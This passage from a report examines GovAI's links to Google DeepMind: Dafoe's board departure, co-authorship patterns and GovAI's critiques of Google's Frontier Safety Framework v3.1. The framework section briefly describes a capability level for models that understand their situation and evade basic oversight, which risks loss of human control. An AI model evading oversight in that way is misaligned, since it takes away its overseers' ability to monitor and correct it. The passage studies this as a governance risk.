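Much of what the paper proposed has since entered law in some form. By early 2026, GovAI was planning research on how companies could comply with new requirements in California, New York and the European Union. Anderljung had served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. It is hard to tell how much the paper contributed to these developments. According to GovAI, witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress. However, its authors had noted that governments were already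 considering versions of the safety standards they proposed. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Freund, Anderljung, Garfinkel and two others, cites the paper for an overview of possible requirements and considers how detailed the rules should be, a question the earlier paper had left open.

### Co-authorship as evidence of a tie

Two of the three papers have more than twenty authors, and sharing such a long author list is weak evidence that two institutions work closely together. For *Frontier AI Regulation*, a person could qualify as an author by giving detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop. According to its title page, authors do not necessarily agree with every claim, and their employers do not necessarily endorse the paper. All three papers also have authors with ties to OpenAI, and on *Frontier AI Regulation* they outnumber those from Google DeepMind.

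Personal ties better explain the author lists. Dafoe, Barnhart, Shevlane and Leung had all worked at GovAI or agreed to join it, and by 2023 they were at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They would have known whom to ask to contribute even if their employers had no agreement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote with six DeepMind researchers before his move, had only eight authors and is stronger evidence of close collaboration.

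There were also smaller joint papers in 2023. GovAI lists Dafoe as an author of *Democratising AI*, which separates four meanings of "AI democratisation". Its lead author, Elizabeth Seger, was a research scholar at GovAI. Trask, Garfinkel, Bluemke and Collins wrote a paper on how privacy technologies could help with AI governance, continuing their earlier work on structured transparency. That paper did not link GovAI to Dafoe's group, and perhaps not to Google DeepMind at all, because Trask also leads OpenMined, a separate organisation.

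The collaboration seems to have faded after 2023. GovAI highlighted 11 papers in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, and did not name Dafoe, Barnhart or Ho among their authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* was one of only three highlights in the previous report. Later joint work may exist, because the highlights come from much longer lists and GovAI shortened the author lists of two of the 11 papers. GovAI's closest research partner in 2024 appears to have been the UK AI Security Institute. They published papers together on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use.

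In November 2025 Victoria Krakovna, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a talk at GovAI's London office on what had changed in the two years since the first global AI safety summit. Leung also spoke, and a member of Anthropic's policy staff joined the panel discussion.

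## Dafoe leaves the board and GovAI assesses company safety policies, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 GovAI still listed Dafoe as its President. His formal role in running the organisation ended later that year, when GovAI left its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, and became a separate legal entity. GovAI had expected independence to help it work in more countries and build closer relationships with its main partners.

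### A new legal form and a new board

GovAI now consists of two legal entities, a US non-profit with 501(c)(3) charitable status and a British non-profit company that it wholly controls. Each has its own staff and board, but the American board has the final say. In the annual reports for 2024 and 2025, the British board consisted of Toby Ord and two GovAI employees, Markus Anderljung and operations manager Paul Harding.

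The change also made the board's decisions binding. GovAI had promised that the advisory board would take over the legal authority of Effective Ventures' trustees once the sponsorship ended. The board did so in 2024, but Dafoe, who had chaired it, and Ajeya Cotra were no longer members. GovAI wrote that both "have departed" when the formal board was established. It thanked them for three years of service and credited them with helping to shape the organisation after it left Oxford, but it didn't say why they left. Dafoe therefore seems never to have sat on the board while its decisions were binding.

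The two people who left were the only board member who worked for an AI company and the only one who worked for GovAI's largest funder. GovAI did not give this as the reason for the change.

To replace them, GovAI vetted dozens of candidates and invited two. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a University of Cambridge programme on the future of AI and was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both already had ties to GovAI. Ding has co-written papers with Dafoe, though that is a much weaker tie to Google DeepMind than working there. GovAI also listed Ding's 2023 study of Chinese language models among its own publications. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Garfinkel co-wrote a 2023 GovAI report on making powerful models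 freely available.

In late November 2026, GovAI listed four directors: Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Ord, a director in the 2025 annual report, was no longer listed. None of the four has a listed job at a company that develops frontier AI.

### Dafoe as an affiliate

Dafoe is now an affiliate of GovAI, a role that doesn't include a board seat. The affiliate list has 26 names, including two adjunct fellows. Four of them work at Google DeepMind: Dafoe, Joslyn Barnhart, William Isaac and Andrew Trask. None of the 26 is listed as working at OpenAI or Anthropic, Google DeepMind's closest competitors.

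Two web pages still describe the old arrangement. The Oxford Martin School's profile of Dafoe lists him as a GovAI board member and gives the title he held before his promotion. GovAI's page on governance and conflicts of interest still lists Effective Ventures as its sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisors. That page matters more because it also contains the recusal rules, which cover affiliates as well as staff. It is unclear whether the new board has kept those rules, and so whether they still apply to Dafoe.

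### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Meanwhile, GovAI has increasingly studied company safety frameworks, a type of policy Dafoe's group has helped write. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, according to the version list in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The latest revision, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest version in late September.

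Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. To set these levels, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Each of the five levels has a recommended security level, based on a scale developed by RAND, to stop people from stealing or altering the model.

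| Risk | What a model can do at the critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Reliably and greatly change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result | Level 2+ |
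| Faster AI research | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Automated AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition to the scale. It adds protection against employees who misuse their access and against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

Google tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. The testers give the model extra tools and computing power, because users may later do the same. They also set an alert threshold below each critical level, so they have time to respond before a model reaches it. If a model reaches a critical level, Google adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring its users. It then prepares a safety case, and an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable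 before release. For the two levels on AI research, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval, because a model that speeds up AI development could be dangerous even if it is never released.

Version 3.1 also introduced two lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

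### The part played by Dafoe's group

Most of the evidence for the group's part in the framework comes from 2024. Dafoe co-wrote the launch announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), and his group's job advert from that September also mentioned the framework. He did not co-write *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the third version. Version 3.1's governance section names no team. The group therefore helped with the early framework, but there is no good evidence of its part in the current one.

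A reorganisation in 2026 made the division of work harder to follow. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

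Helen King, who co-wrote both framework announcements, heads the team, according to a Russian-language report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The team's work includes assessing whether models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, one of the risks the framework covers. King replied that her team would continue its work unchanged and keep its access to Google DeepMind and to computing power. Darth Sahara does not mention Dafoe's group, which may have stayed where it was.

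### GovAI's research on company frameworks

Many AI companies published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That November, GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute held a conference on how to write and apply them. About 100 people came from the companies, universities and civil society, and speakers presented 51 papers.

In the year Dafoe left the board, GovAI published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which outsiders can use to judge a company's framework. GovAI had accepted in 2021 that Dafoe would have a conflict of interest over a ranking of companies. The rubric resembles such a ranking but is less sensitive because it doesn't grade any company. GovAI has not disclosed whether Dafoe stayed out of decisions about the rubric.

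A framework with a good grade may still have little effect if the company does not follow it. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which Garfinkel co-wrote, examines how independent reviewers could check whether a company keeps its commitments. Under version 3.1, Google itself reviews the framework and its compliance at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" consider the results. An outside reviewer would have less reason to overlook a failure, but would need access to confidential information about Google's models and security.

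Another GovAI paper from 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, is about companies that may relax their safeguards because of what a competitor has released. GovAI's researchers wrote it without co-authors from industry, and GovAI reported that they had identified concerns with this practice.

Google's framework lets the company take other models into account in two ways. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. If so, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It can also accept less security than it recommends if its protection is at least as strong as that of similar models.

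The case for these provisions is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, restricting another one prevents little harm. Google also argues that its security recommendations will only work if the whole field adopts them. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the others. A company that wants to release a model also has a commercial reason to conclude that a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

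The GovAI paper came out before version 3.1, so it cannot have assessed the current wording. GovAI planned further research in 2026 on how companies should take competitors' models into account, which suggests it does not want companies to ignore them altogether.

GovAI's annual reports describe the rubric and both 2025 papers without naming Google DeepMind or any other company. They also cover a survey GovAI ran with the OECD, in which experts generally agreed that several parties should set the thresholds for dangerous AI together. Google's framework allows for outside advice, but Google sets its own thresholds.

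### GovAI's 2026 review of Google's framework

In 2026 a member of GovAI's team assessed Google DeepMind in a blog post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Four colleagues, including Anderljung and Jonas Freund, commented on drafts. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent GovAI's official position.

The author thought version 3.1 was a meaningful improvement because the tracked levels should lead Google to act before a risk becomes severe, and stronger protection against insiders seemed timely. The author also tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep a single framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a separate framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, a step GovAI staff had argued was unnecessary.

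The post also had four main criticisms:

- **Outside scrutiny.** Google promises to involve external experts "as needed" but does not commit to when it will consult them or what it will show them. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.
- **Weapons.** The tracked and critical levels differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and Google does not explain how it would tell the two apart.
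- **Loss of control.** It is unclear which tests would show that a model has become stealthy enough to reach the tracked level. The author considered this level arguably the most important one to get right.
- **Governance.** Google does not identify who makes each decision, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

The last criticism is correct. The governance section is three sentences long and establishes only that responsibilities exist and that staff can refer problems upwards, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dafoe's group has any say over a release.

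Google DeepMind has since gone further than the framework requires on one of these points. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers the overall risk of losing control of the model, which is close to the kind of risk report the post had recommended. However, the framework still contains no firm promise of outside testing, so the company could drop the practice more easily than if it had committed to it in writing.

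In a 2026 piece, GovAI argued that embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work inside a company, allow deeper and more flexible study of risks that depend on the company's internal systems and practices. A reviewer who sees only published documents would struggle to discover, for example, who can stop a release at Google. As well as closely examining Google DeepMind's framework, GovAI analysed a major update to Anthropic's safety policy.

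The review shows that GovAI's staff are willing to criticise Dafoe's employer in public. But it appeared more than a year after he left the board, so it doesn't show whether GovAI would have published it while he was on it. The criticism was also fairly mild, and the author was positive about the update overall.

### Advice to AI companies

Besides assessing frameworks, GovAI helps companies write them. In 2024 it gave feedback to some of the companies that had made the Seoul commitments, and in 2025 it advised companies on designing and using their frameworks. Garfinkel wrote that requests for this help were growing. On its website, GovAI also offers "bespoke analysis" to governments and private companies.

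GovAI has not named the companies it advised, and there is no evidence that Google DeepMind was one of them. DeepMind is a plausible candidate, though, because by May 2024 it had adopted the kind of policy the Seoul commitments call for, and it revised its framework twice in 2025.

This advice creates a possible conflict of interest unrelated to Dafoe. A researcher who has helped a company write its framework may be reluctant to give it a poor grade, and may want to stay on good terms with the company to keep advising it. But advisers can also learn how a company applies its policy, which the published text may not reveal. If GovAI named the companies it had advised, readers could take this into account when reading its assessments of those companies' frameworks.
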